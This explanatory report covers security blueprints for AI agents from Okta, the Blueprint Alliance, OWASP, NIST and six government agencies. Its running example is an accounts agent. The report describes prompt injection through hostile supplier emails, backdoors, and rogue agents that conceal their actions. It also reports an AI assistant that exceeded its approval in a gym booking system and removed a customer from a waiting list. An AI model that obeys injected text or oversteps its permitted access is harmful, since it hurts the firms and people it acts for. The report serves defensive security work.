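# How industry blueprints for securing AI agents combine identity controls, prompt-injection defences and patching

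## What has to be protected when an AI agent acts for an organisation?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it can use over many steps to carry out a task. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can also search a company's files, send messages, change records or start a payment. Since 2025, security vendors, industry coalitions and government bodies have published blueprints for the controls that an organisation running agents needs. The blueprints arrange these controls in layers, each aimed at one kind of danger: access that is too wide or that nobody can trace, hostile text that redirects an agent, agents that work against their owners, and flaws in the software around the agents.

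The word "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The Forum describes an agent broadly as a system that uses external tools to pursue a user's goals, which covers both a single assistant and a deep hierarchy of agents that hand work to one another. Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand put more weight on autonomy in their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They describe agents as systems that accept loosely specified objectives, make long-term plans and run without continuous human intervention.

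### An accounts agent at work

Suppose a manufacturing firm sets up an agent in its accounts department. The agent reads emails from suppliers, looks up invoices in the accounting system and can propose payments, which someone in the finance team approves or rejects. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. The email reader and invoice lookup are retrieval tools, while the payment proposal is an execution tool and carries most of the financial risk.

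A tool call is a request by an agent to another program. For example, when a supplier emails to ask why an invoice is unpaid, the program that runs the agent sends the model one text containing the firm's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the supplier's email. The model cannot open the accounting system itself, so it writes a request, in a fixed format, that names the lookup tool and gives the invoice number. The program reads the request, runs the lookup and adds the result to that text. The model then writes another request, perhaps proposing a payment, or drafts a reply.

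This loop can repeat many times within one task, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Every action passes through the surrounding program, often called the harness, so the Frontier Model Forum regards the harness as a natural place to log, check or block actions.

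Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connections that developers had to write for each new data source. A tool's provider runs a server, and the agent's application can request a list of tools from it. Each tool performs a single operation and has defined inputs and outputs, according to the protocol's documentation on *server concepts*.

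The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before they invoke any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. A firm that adopts MCP therefore has to make sure that someone has built the consent screens and access limits.

When the lookup tool contacts the accounting system, that system needs proof of who is making the request. The proof is a credential, which is a password, secret key or digital token that ties its holder to an identity. One definition of *credential* in NIST's glossary begins "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". The accounting system checks the credential but not the reasoning behind the request, so a thief who copies the agent's key can generally do whatever the agent can do.

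### Neither an employee nor an ordinary program

Firms already have security rules for staff and for software, and an agent fits neither set well.

A conventional payments program follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, so a security team can list the records it needs and block the rest. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, based on the text it has read, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that even identical prompts can lead to different actions. This makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its present task needs, because nobody can easily say how much access that is. The rule is old, and the definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry already covers "processes acting on behalf of users". Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully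 predictable when the organisation deploys it.

Employees and AI agents can both be unpredictable, but an accounts clerk logs in as one person, works at a speed colleagues can follow, and will usually notice that a stranger's email is not an order from the finance director. An agent may act for several people in a day, create sub-agents to do parts of the work, and move faster than anyone can watch. The Frontier Model Forum notes that common login standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, whether a person or a machine. With an agent, there are at least two parties to record, the agent and the person it acted for.

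### Four ways the accounts agent can go wrong

The quickest way to get the accounts agent running is to give it the finance manager's login. But this also lets it change suppliers' bank details and approve its own proposals, which its job does not require, and the accounting system will log all of this under the manager's name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which a fictional procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look normal because a trusted identity carried out every step. Poor handling of credentials adds to the danger, because attackers can steal keys that are long-lived, shared between agents or badly protected.

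Excessive access does harm only when someone or something misuses it. Anyone who knows the accounts department's email address can try to misuse it through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. A hostile email to the accounts agent might ask for a payment to a new bank account. The sender doesn't need a password or have to break into the firm's systems.

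Ordinary invoice fraud can look much like prompt injection from the outside, but Kim and colleagues distinguish injected instructions from malicious data, such as false values that an attacker supplies for a financial transaction. A forged invoice with the wrong account number contains no command, so the agent could follow its real instructions and still propose paying a thief. To catch the forgery, the organisation would have to compare the account number with the bank details on file, because a search for hidden commands would find nothing.

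A rogue agent works against its owner's interests, whether an attacker redirected or planted it or it misbehaves on its own. Kim and colleagues describe attacks that plant a backdoor inside the model, which the attacker can activate later. They consider attacks of this kind less practical because the attacker needs access to the agent's internals.

AI agents have already misbehaved on a small scale without any attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, described an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The assistant did what its user had asked, but by means the user had not approved, which researchers call specification gaming. In the same way, an accounts agent told to clear all unpaid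 invoices by Friday might propose paying the disputed ones.

Prompt injection and rogue agents overlap as dangers, since an agent that obeys a hostile email is a rogue agent while it does so. They still need different controls, because injection arrives in text the agent reads, while an agent can also go rogue without reading any hostile text. In that case, its actions may be the only evidence.

The last danger is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use regardless of what the model decides. (Most of the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry are wider, and also count weaknesses in procedures and internal controls.) The accounts agent relies on a lot of conventional software, including a mail server, a program that extracts text from attached invoices, and an MCP server in front of the accounting system. A flaw in the extraction program might let an attacker take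 control of the machine and copy the agent's key. Tools need particular care because whatever they return goes straight into the text the model reads. A compromised tool is therefore, in the Frontier Model Forum's analysis, a source of both malicious code and prompt injection.

### Why no patch removes prompt injection

A patch is a change to installed software that removes a flaw, though NIST's *patching* entry also covers changes that add new features. NIST's *patch management* (2016) entry describes patches as "often the only fully effective solution" to software flaws. If the attachment program mishandles a malformed file, its maker can fix the faulty code and release a patch, which stops that file from doing harm once the firm installs it.

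Prompt injection cannot be fixed by correcting a line of code, because it follows from how a language model takes in text. The firm's instructions, an employee's question, the supplier's email and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers add tags to mark where each part came from. The model is supposed to obey the firm and the user, and to treat text from tools as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models do not reliably keep track of these tags and instead infer the source of a passage from how it sounds. A command hidden in a web page can therefore pass for the user's own words, even though its tag marks it as outside material.

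SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types text into a web form and the database behind the form executes it as a command. Databases treat commands and data differently, so programmers could prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent distinction to enforce because they only predict the next token, and concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

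Some researchers are trying to make the model itself distinguish instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) represents each token differently depending on which of the two it belongs to, and this design lowered the success rate of attacks. But the paper covers only single-turn use, and the accounts agent reads, looks things up and acts over many turns.

For now, a firm has to plan for an agent that will sometimes obey the wrong person. Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with little authority tricks it into using its greater authority on their behalf. Ordinary software can be fixed to prevent this, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they can't be. A designer should therefore consider how much damage an attacker could do with the agent's tools. If that is more than the firm can tolerate, David C suggests, a language model may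 be the wrong choice for the job.

### Defence in depth

Any one control can fail, so the blueprints depend on defence in depth, which means using several controls, each meant to catch what another misses. The idea is much older than AI agents. The Center for Internet Security's *defense in depth* guide assumes that no individual action can stop every threat, and recommends enough redundancy to cover the failure of any one mechanism. NIST's *defense-in-depth* entry defines the term to include people and operations as well as technology, and one of the controls in the accounts department is a person.

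In a well-protected firm, a filter might scan a hostile email for hidden commands and miss one. The model follows the command and submits a request to change a supplier's bank details, but the accounting system rejects it because the agent's credential does not cover such changes. The agent then proposes a payment to the new account. A fixed rule outside the model holds the proposal because the account is not on file, and a clerk phones the supplier. The log records which agent made both requests and which email it had just read. If the agent had been using the finance manager's login and there had been no rule on new accounts, the same email could have cost the firm money.

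The arrangement works only if the controls do not all fail for the same reason. A filter that is itself a language model may fail on the same text that misled the agent. A clerk who sees dozens of harmless proposals a day may stop reading them. The Frontier Model Forum worries that approval steps create an illusion of oversight when people click through them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend overlapping layers of defence, but also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent involved in payments, even one that can only propose them, fits that advice poorly, and a firm that deploys one is relying on its defences more than the six agencies would.

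| Danger | What it could look like in the accounts department | Layer meant to address it |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive or untraceable access | The agent uses the finance manager's login and can change bank details | Identity controls: a separate credential for the agent, least privilege, logs that name the agent |
| Prompt injection | The agent takes a sentence in a supplier's email as an order | Prompt-injection defences: controls that mark or screen outside text and limit what the agent can do after reading it |
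| Rogue agent | The agent proposes payment of disputed invoices to meet a deadline | Monitoring and runtime controls: checks outside the model that watch the agent as it acts and can stop it |
| Vulnerability in the surrounding software | A flaw in the program that opens attachments exposes the agent's key | Vulnerability management: finding flaws and installing patches |

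## Who has published blueprints, and what does each cover?

Vendors have written the most detailed blueprints for securing AI agents, and they sell many of the controls they recommend. One blueprint began in March 2026 as a single company's product framework, and by September twelve companies had put their names to an expanded version. Government agencies, a standards institute and groups of security practitioners have addressed the same dangers, mostly through lists of risks, advice and plans. None of these documents is legally binding, so firms can combine or ignore them.

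### Okta's three questions

Okta (2026), which sells software for managing who can log in to a company's systems and what they can access, announced its "blueprint for the secure agentic enterprise" on 16 March. The blueprint consists of three questions: where are a firm's agents, what can they connect to, and what can they do?

To answer "where are my agents?", a firm has to find the agents it approved and also its "shadow agents", which employees have connected to company systems without approval. Okta's software detects these connections, shows what each agent can reach, and adds the agent to a directory with a named human owner. For "what can they connect to?", Okta offers a gateway between agents and their tools, a vault that stores agents' credentials and regularly replaces them, and a server that decides whether to grant access. Under "what can they do?" come regular access reviews,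 logs of tool calls, and a "kill switch" that cancels all of an agent's access tokens at once. (An access token is a temporary digital pass, unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads.)

Okta matched its own features to every question and described its new product, Okta for AI Agents, as "the first and best implementation of the blueprint". It planned to release the product on 30 April, and warned that features not yet on sale might arrive late or never. As evidence that firms need such a product, Okta cited research in which 88% of organisations reported confirmed or suspected AI agent security incidents, while only 22% treated agents as independent entities with their own identities.

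The announcement mentions neither prompt injection nor patching. In the accounts department described earlier, Okta's controls could give the agent its own credential and cut off its access once someone noticed strange payment proposals. But the framework has no step for screening the supplier's email that caused those proposals, or for patching the attachment program if a flaw in it had exposed the agent's key.

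### Twelve vendors and their interests

On 22 September 2026, the Blueprint Alliance published a much longer design, *Governing agentic execution* (2026). Its twelve founding members are AWS (Amazon's cloud-computing business), CrowdStrike, Databricks, Docker, Google Cloud, Lovable, Okta, Proofpoint, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Wiz and Zscaler. The manufacturer GE Appliances and the disaster-relief charity World Central Kitchen are advisers. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Okta-led alliance unveils blueprint for AI agent security* that the alliance expects the advisers to help test whether the design works in settings as different as factories and disaster zones.

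The members call their design an open reference architecture, meaning a general plan that any organisation can adapt to its own systems. Adoption is voluntary, but all twelve members stand to gain if customers use the design.

Okta sells identity management. In the month of the launch, it was also promoting a gateway that monitors agents' actions and authorises them in real time (Anthony, 2026, *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*). Such gateways are central to the alliance's design. CrowdStrike is best known for detecting attacks on computers, but it also competes with Okta through its own identity product for agents (Stevens, 2026, *Agentic Identity Provider arrives at CrowdStrike Fal.Con*). Proofpoint screens email, Wiz looks for weaknesses in cloud systems and Zscaler inspects network traffic, so the design creates work for each of them.

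The other members profit mainly when firms run more agents. AWS and Google Cloud rent out the computers that agents run on, and Databricks sells a platform for the data they use. Docker makes tools for running programs in isolated compartments. Salesforce and ServiceNow sell business software with agents built in, and Lovable sells a tool that builds applications from written descriptions. Security worries hinder their sales, and the alliance presents its paper as a way for security chiefs to "safely accelerate agent adoption".

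Consultancies have an interest too. The paper devotes a chapter to global system integrators, large consulting firms that install and run other companies' software. The members expect these firms to assess a customer's existing controls, score each agent's risk and do much of the continuing work.

### The case for a shared design

The vendors argue that no single company can secure agents, because agents cross too many products. An agent may be built on one company's platform, log in through another's and take data from several more, while another company's software monitors it (Campus Technology, *Industry Alliance Targets Common Security Model for AI Agents*, 2026). Dan Mountstephen, an Okta executive, told Lagonsin that securing agents "isn't something any single vendor can accomplish alone". Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy chief security officer, made the same case in an interview at the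 company's conference (Gayton, *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance*, 2026).

The accounts agent shows why this is plausible. An email filter might detect a suspicious message from a supplier, but it can't block a payment in the accounting system. The accounting system can block the payment, but it has no information about the message unless the two products can exchange warnings in a format both can process.

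This is a good argument for common formats and joint testing, but a weaker one for letting vendors decide which controls a firm needs, since a standards body could also coordinate the formats. The members said in September that they were testing their products against several open standards for sharing warnings and logs, and would publish the results as they finished. Until they do, a buyer has to take their word that the products work together.

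Founding members of the alliance also continue to publish their own designs, so a firm that wants one agreed plan will find several. Docker wrote *Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, another "vendor-neutral" architecture, with two security firms, Snyk and Keycard. CrowdStrike had announced a blueprint with the chip maker NVIDIA in March.

### The alliance's four questions

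The alliance kept Okta's opening question and combined connections and permissions under "What can they do?" It added separate questions for monitoring ("What are they doing?") and containment ("How do I respond?").

"Where are my agents?" covers discovery, checking and registration. It advises firms to look for unapproved agents in cloud accounts, network traffic, browsers, employees' devices, email and factory equipment. This search must comply with privacy and employment law, because software that detects agents also monitors staff. The firm then checks each agent for known software flaws, unsafe settings and signs of tampering. It also scans the agent's tools for malicious code and tests the agent against known prompt-injection attacks in an isolated environment. An approved agent goes into a directory with its own cryptographic identity and an accountable owner.

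The paper requires registration only for agents that the organisation hosts and for sub-agents with their own permissions. An assistant on an employee's laptop, or a short-lived sub-agent that inherits its parent's permissions, does not need its own directory entry. The members rely on containment and limits on delegation for these agents instead. Lagonsin described a broader design in which every agent has a distinct identity.

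"What can they do?" covers permissions, which can be as broad as a whole application or as narrow as particular rows in a database. When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can use only the permissions that both of them hold. Suppose the accounts agent can read invoices and propose payments, and it hands a task to a sub-agent that can read invoices and staff records. For that task, the sub-agent can only read invoices.

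Some of the alliance's rules would apply directly to payments. No agent should be able to both create and approve a financial transaction. Purchases above a set amount, such as $1,000, should need further approval even if the agent has technical permission to make them. An agent can ask for wider access, but its owner has to agree, since the agent might otherwise manipulate an automated process into granting too much.

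Permissions set in advance cannot show what an agent does with them, so "What are they doing?" covers runtime controls, which check or limit an agent while it acts. Many of these controls sit in gateways, programs through which an agent's requests have to pass. The alliance distinguishes five kinds:

- An AI gateway controls requests to the language model.
- An MCP gateway controls traffic between agents and their tools.
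- A security gateway searches content for prompt injection and malicious code.
- An agent gateway ties each request to a particular agent and checks the action it wants to take.
- An API gateway guards the business systems themselves, and makes its own decision on every request even if other gateways have already approved it.

The design also calls for software that learns an agent's usual behaviour and flags departures from it. Other checks compare the agent's planned tool calls with the ones it makes, or look for confidential data leaving the company. The members want these checks to cover what an agent uses data for, as well as whether it is allowed to read it. For example, the accounts agent might need a supplier's bank details to check an invoice, but has no reason to include them in a reply to a different supplier.

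"How do I respond?" covers containment and recovery. The members recommend the least disruptive action that fits the risk, which might mean slowing an agent's requests, cancelling its tokens or cutting it off from the network. Shutting down the program is a last resort, partly because it destroys evidence held in memory. Before the agent returns to work, the firm rechecks its identity, code and settings and records what went wrong. The firm then restores access in stages, perhaps starting with read-only access to records.

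The members acknowledge that a stop command has limits. They write that remote containment offers "a false sense of security" if the platform cannot pause one agent without disrupting other work. They also warn that suddenly cutting off an agent that controls factory equipment could create a physical hazard.

Logs and risk signals connect the four parts of the design. A risk signal is a machine-readable warning that one security product sends to another. Several weak signals together can justify a response. The alliance wants the system to record an agent's actions from outside the agent, because a compromised agent could falsify its own log.

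### Goals and working practice

Parts of this design do not exist yet in most organisations. The alliance calls granting access separately for each task "aspirational", and expects firms to combine short-lived permissions with a baseline of standing permissions. It uses the same word for tracing authority through a long chain of agents, which today's tools cannot do reliably. Fully automated recovery is also still a target, as most organisations need a person to approve at least one step.

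The paper includes five scenarios. In one, the system detects a compromised agent and contains it without waiting for a person. The members based the scenarios on patterns in their early work with customers, and state that the scenarios are not evidence of results in real deployments. The scenarios show how the parts should fit together, but don't measure how often a real system would catch the attack or how many harmless agents it would stop.

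The alliance does not expect a firm to build everything at once. It recommends this order:

1. Bring logs from all systems together in one common format, because nobody can investigate a faulty rule or judge an agent's behaviour without them.
2. Find the agents that are already running before writing any access rules.
3. Register those agents, with verified identities and owners.
4. Set detailed permissions before relying on software that judges what an agent intends to do.
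5. Monitor agents long enough to learn what is normal before automating the response, since false alarms would make staff distrust the whole system.
6. Test the kill switch regularly on an agent that does no live work.
7. Review agents' access as often as employees' access.

The members state that their own deployments followed this order, but they name no customers and give no measurements. The order makes sense for the early steps, since a firm cannot set sensible permissions for agents it has not found. However, agents that are already running keep their existing access while the firm collects logs and fills in the directory. A firm whose accounts agent uses the finance manager's login would be wise to fix that first.

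### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, released a list of risks three months before Okta's first blueprint. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced the ten entries:

| OWASP's name | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text gives the agent a different objective |
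| Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a destructive way |
| Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a tool or other component that the agent loads as it runs |
| Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary-language input leads the agent to run harmful code |
| Memory & Context Poisoning | Hostile material in the agent's memory changes its behaviour later |
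| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
| Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and does more damage at each step |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action |
| Rogue Agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on aims of its own |

A list of risks helps a firm check its plans for gaps, but unlike an architecture, it leaves the firm to choose controls and decide where to put them. OWASP published suggested countermeasures alongside the risks and planned a voluntary scheme to recognise and certify organisations that adopt the list.

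OWASP's categories also don't correspond one-to-one with the four dangers in this field. OWASP uses "rogue agent" for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and puts an agent that follows an attacker's hidden text under Agent Goal Hijack. Its entry on human trust covers a failure that technical controls can easily miss. Even with valid credentials and an approval step that works as designed, the accounts agent might explain a fraudulent payment so convincingly that the clerk approves it.

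OWASP has no agent security product to sell, but some of its expert reviewers came from companies that do: AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Oracle and the agent security company Zenity. Others came from NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The AWS reviewer is also a leader of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that has published its own paper on agent identity. Using outside reviewers from several competing firms makes it harder for any one vendor to shape the list around its product, though the reviewers may share assumptions about what customers should buy.

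### Government guidance and planned standards

The joint guidance on agentic AI cited in the previous section appeared on 30 April 2026 in the United States and 1 May in Australia. NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security centre, lists its authors as the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The NSA (2026) calls the document a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet". It is advice and creates no new legal duty, but because it comes from six national agencies, it may influence auditors, insurers and customers.

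The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models and warn that a phishing email could lead an agent to download malware. Their other concerns include excessive permissions, unclear accountability, and complex systems in which one failure sets off others, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

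The recommended controls resemble the alliance's. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian centre, summarises them as strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight, all within an organisation's existing security framework. It also advises organisations to introduce agents gradually.

The two documents differ most over which jobs to give an agent. The alliance advises firms to match controls to risk, so an agent that carries out financial transactions gets stronger containment than one that only reads documents. The agencies would keep agents away from sensitive work for now. A firm considering an accounts agent could use the alliance's paper to build one more safely, but the government guidance gives it reason to consider not building one. The alliance's members, unlike the agencies, earn money if the firm goes ahead.

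NIST has so far offered a programme of work, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched in February 2026. ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards, described three aims in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026): to help industry develop standards for agents and strengthen American leadership in international standards bodies; to support open-source protocols; and to advance research on agent security and identity. ANSI also reported that guidelines would follow in the coming months.

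The launch imposed no requirements. NIST's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, describes the standards as "industry-led", so vendors will probably have a large part in writing them. The page also gives "cementing U.S. dominance" in technology as a goal. NIST sells no products, but the initiative serves a national economic interest as well as a security one.

### A toolkit from security chiefs

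In July, Damore (2026) reported in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* that more than 30 chief information security officers had met weekly in early 2026 through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a membership group for security leaders. They produced a voluntary toolkit on how to govern agents, put security controls in place, monitor what agents do and manage operational risks.

Security chiefs buy these products rather than sell them, so they have reason to ask whether a control is worth its cost. But Damore's article is more an announcement than an independent review, because it appeared in SC Media, whose publisher, CyberRisk Alliance, also hosts the toolkit. It invites readers to apply to join the Collaborative and reports no results from firms that have used the toolkit.

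### Where patching is thin

These documents cover identity best and patching worst. In its long paper, the Blueprint Alliance tells firms to keep an inventory of known vulnerabilities in agents' code, components and models, and to build agents from minimal software packages that contain fewer flaws. But the paper mentions patching only once, in a list of continuing tasks for consultancies. It sets no deadline for installing patches and does not explain which flaws to fix first. Patching is also absent from the alliance's seven starting steps.

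Two of the ten risks on OWASP's list, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and Unexpected Code Execution, often involve software flaws, but none of the ten is about failing to install patches. The government agencies rely on organisations' existing security frameworks, which usually include patching.

The new documents may omit patching largely because they concentrate on what is new, and firms had patching programmes long before they had agents. But an existing programme can only cover software that its managers know about. If an employee has installed an MCP server to connect an agent to the accounting system, the patching team may have no record of it. The alliance's inventory could close this gap if someone passes its findings to that team. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announced a separate coalition that plans to fix and disclose vulnerabilities using open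 technologies.

| Document | Identity | Prompt injection | Rogue agents | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, March 2026 blueprint | Main subject | Not mentioned | Kill switch that cancels access | Not mentioned |
| Blueprint Alliance, September 2026 architecture | Main subject | Scanners, gateways and tests | Monitoring, containment and recovery | One mention, plus checks for known flaws |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, OWASP list | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Agent Goal Hijack; Memory & Context Poisoning | Rogue Agents | Related software risks, but no entry on patching |
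| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, joint guidance | Strict privileges and strong identity management | A risk inherited from language models | Monitoring and human oversight | Mainly through existing security frameworks |
| NIST, standards initiative | Planned research | Not named in its three aims | Not named in its three aims | Not named in its three aims |
| Damore, outline of the security chiefs' toolkit | Not named separately from general controls | Not named | Monitoring of agent activity | Not named |

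## How do identity controls limit an agent?

An agent identity is a record and credential that belong to one agent, so that an organisation can permit and trace its actions and revoke its access. Authentication uses this identity to establish who is making a request, and authorisation uses it to decide whether to allow the request. For example, an accounting system can authenticate an accounts agent but still block it from changing a supplier's bank details.

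Many organisations take shortcuts that make both checks useless. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, describes employees who share their passwords with agents and developers who give agents long-lived API keys. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service. It does not prove who is using it, it usually gives access to the whole service, and people often leave it unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs under an employee's account on a laptop can also impersonate that employee. Identity specialists have fought these habits for decades, so NIST recommends starting from their existing standards.

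*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), takes the same approach. Its contributors include employees of Amazon, Cisco, Google, IBM and Intel. The paper advises firms to extend the identity systems they use for staff and software, and warns against building a parallel system for agents. Its main example is an invoice agent, which checks invoices against purchase orders, proposes payments and makes small ones by itself.

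### Finding and registering the agent

A firm first has to find the agents that nobody registered. These shadow agents often run on an employee's access or a shared key, so the accounting system identifies only the key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore recommends an inventory that records not only credentials but also which tools each agent can call, which data can influence it, which sub-agents it can create, and who is accountable for it. The review also warns that heavy paperwork leads people to hide their agents, so registering an agent has to be easier than hiding it.

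Each entry in CoSAI's registry lists the agent's identifier and version, its owner's contact details, its risk tier, and whether it is active or revoked. Surapani and colleagues propose adding the agent's business purpose, its permitted tools, and the point at which a person must approve its actions. The owner of the accounts agent might be the head of the accounts department. She is responsible for the agent's access and must approve any change to it, but she does not have to watch every payment.

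CoSAI wants firms to register every agent and to vary the strength of the other controls depending on what the agent does. A bot that answers common questions from public documents can use a service account (an account for a program) with narrow permissions. An agent that handles money needs short-lived credentials, continuous checks and a person to approve its most important actions.

### A credential of its own

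The agent then needs a way to prove its identity, but it has no existing credential with which to request its first one. Surapani and colleagues address this by separating proof of identity from authority to act. The platform that starts the agent vouches for its identity, but this initial proof gives no access to invoices or payments. The agent can use it only to request permission, which the firm's systems grant after checking the user, the policy and the proposed action.

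For riskier agents, CoSAI also ties the identity to specific code and a specific model. A signed file lists the approved version of each and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. When the agent starts, a separate service checks the agent's loaded software against this file. If someone has swapped the model, the fingerprints differ and the system blocks high-impact actions. But prompt injection changes neither the code nor the model file, so an agent that obeys a hostile email would still pass this check.

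One passage of CoSAI's paper calls for short-lived agent identities, and another calls for persistent ones. The paper's invoice example reconciles the two by giving the agent a lasting record and each running copy its own temporary identity. The guidance on shared accounts is harder to reconcile, because the paper tells firms to eliminate them but allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one service account. An investigator might then know that the crew made a payment but not which agent made it.

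### Permission for one task

Suppose a clerk signs in and asks the accounts agent to prepare payment for everything the firm owes one supplier, Harlow Paper. An authorisation server issues an access token for the job. CoSAI recommends that such tokens last for seconds or minutes, because a thief who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. A firm can also tie the token to a private key that stays with the agent, so that a copied token does not work without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers.

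Surapani and colleagues point out that even a short-lived token can remain valid after the agent's task is finished, or expire halfway through it.

The token should also record delegation, which means that a person or agent has passed on part of its authority. CoSAI prefers an "on-behalf-of" token, which names both the clerk and the agent and has four main fields:

- `sub`, the person whose authority the agent is using
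- `act.sub`, the agent that is acting
- `scope`, the general permissions, such as viewing invoices and proposing payments
- `authorization_details`, the specific operation, such as a payment to one supplier up to a set amount

The authorisation server signs the token, so the accounting system can detect any attempt to change these fields.

An agent should have only the access that the user's permissions, its own permissions and the task's permissions all allow. If these set different limits on an amount of money, the lowest applies.

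| Action | Clerk | Accounts agent | This task | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Her department | All departments | Harlow Paper | Harlow Paper's invoices to her department |
| Propose a payment | Up to $10,000 | Up to $5,000 | Up to $3,200, the amount owed | Up to $3,200 |
| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
| Approve a payment | No | No | No | No |

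The limits in each column prevent a different problem. The clerk's limits stop her from using the agent to read another department's invoices. The agent's limits stop it from changing bank details, which the clerk herself is allowed to do. The task's limits stop it from emailing suppliers while it prepares this payment. If the accounting system instead added the clerk's permissions to the agent's, the agent could do things that neither was supposed to do alone.

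Limits for the task are the hardest to set. A typical permission, such as `files.read`, can't specify the task's purpose or who may receive the information. A newer extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds fields for these details, but a person or program has to turn "pay Harlow Paper what we owe" into a supplier name and an amount. Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted vocabulary for this. If a language model translates the request, hostile text might cause it to request too much. An accounts department could avoid that risk by having the clerk choose the supplier and the maximum amount on an ordinary form.

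Under CoSAI's sample rule for its invoice agent, the payment system accepts a request only if it comes from the agent on behalf of an accounts analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. All these checks happen outside the model. The rule does not check account numbers, so a forged invoice could still get through.

Some tasks, such as a nightly search for overdue invoices, are not done on behalf of a particular user. For these tasks, CoSAI's approach gives the agent a small set of its own permissions, separate from any that staff delegate to it.

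### Keeping secrets out of the model's text

Some tools still need a password or API key, and an agent can leak a secret that appears in the text its model reads. A credential proxy prevents this by holding the secret elsewhere and adding it to a request only after the model has finished writing. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes one version, called a credential broker, which works in this order:

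1. The model writes a tool call that contains a placeholder, such as "accounting key".
2. A gateway on a separate machine checks who is asking and whether the policy allows the call.
3. If it does, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the accounting system.

An attacker who takes over the agent's machine would find the placeholder but no long-lived key. CoSAI's method of setting up agents offers less protection against this attack, because a secrets manager passes credentials to the agent as it starts. That keeps them out of the software package but still puts them on the agent's machine.

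A proxy does not check whether an authorised request is sensible, so a misled agent can still use the key indirectly, within the policy's limits. The proxy also collects many secrets in one place, and Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the gateway defeats the design. Employees can also bypass the protection by accident. MCP lets a tool call pause to ask the user for more information, and NIST warns that the request could be for a password, although the protocol advises against this.

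### Logging, review and removal

With both names in the token, the accounting system can log which agent made a request and for whom. CoSAI's logs also include the action, the decision, the version of the rule behind it, and a number shared by all events in the same piece of work. A firm should be able to use these records to work out which agents were active last month, what each could do at the time, and why the system allowed a particular payment.

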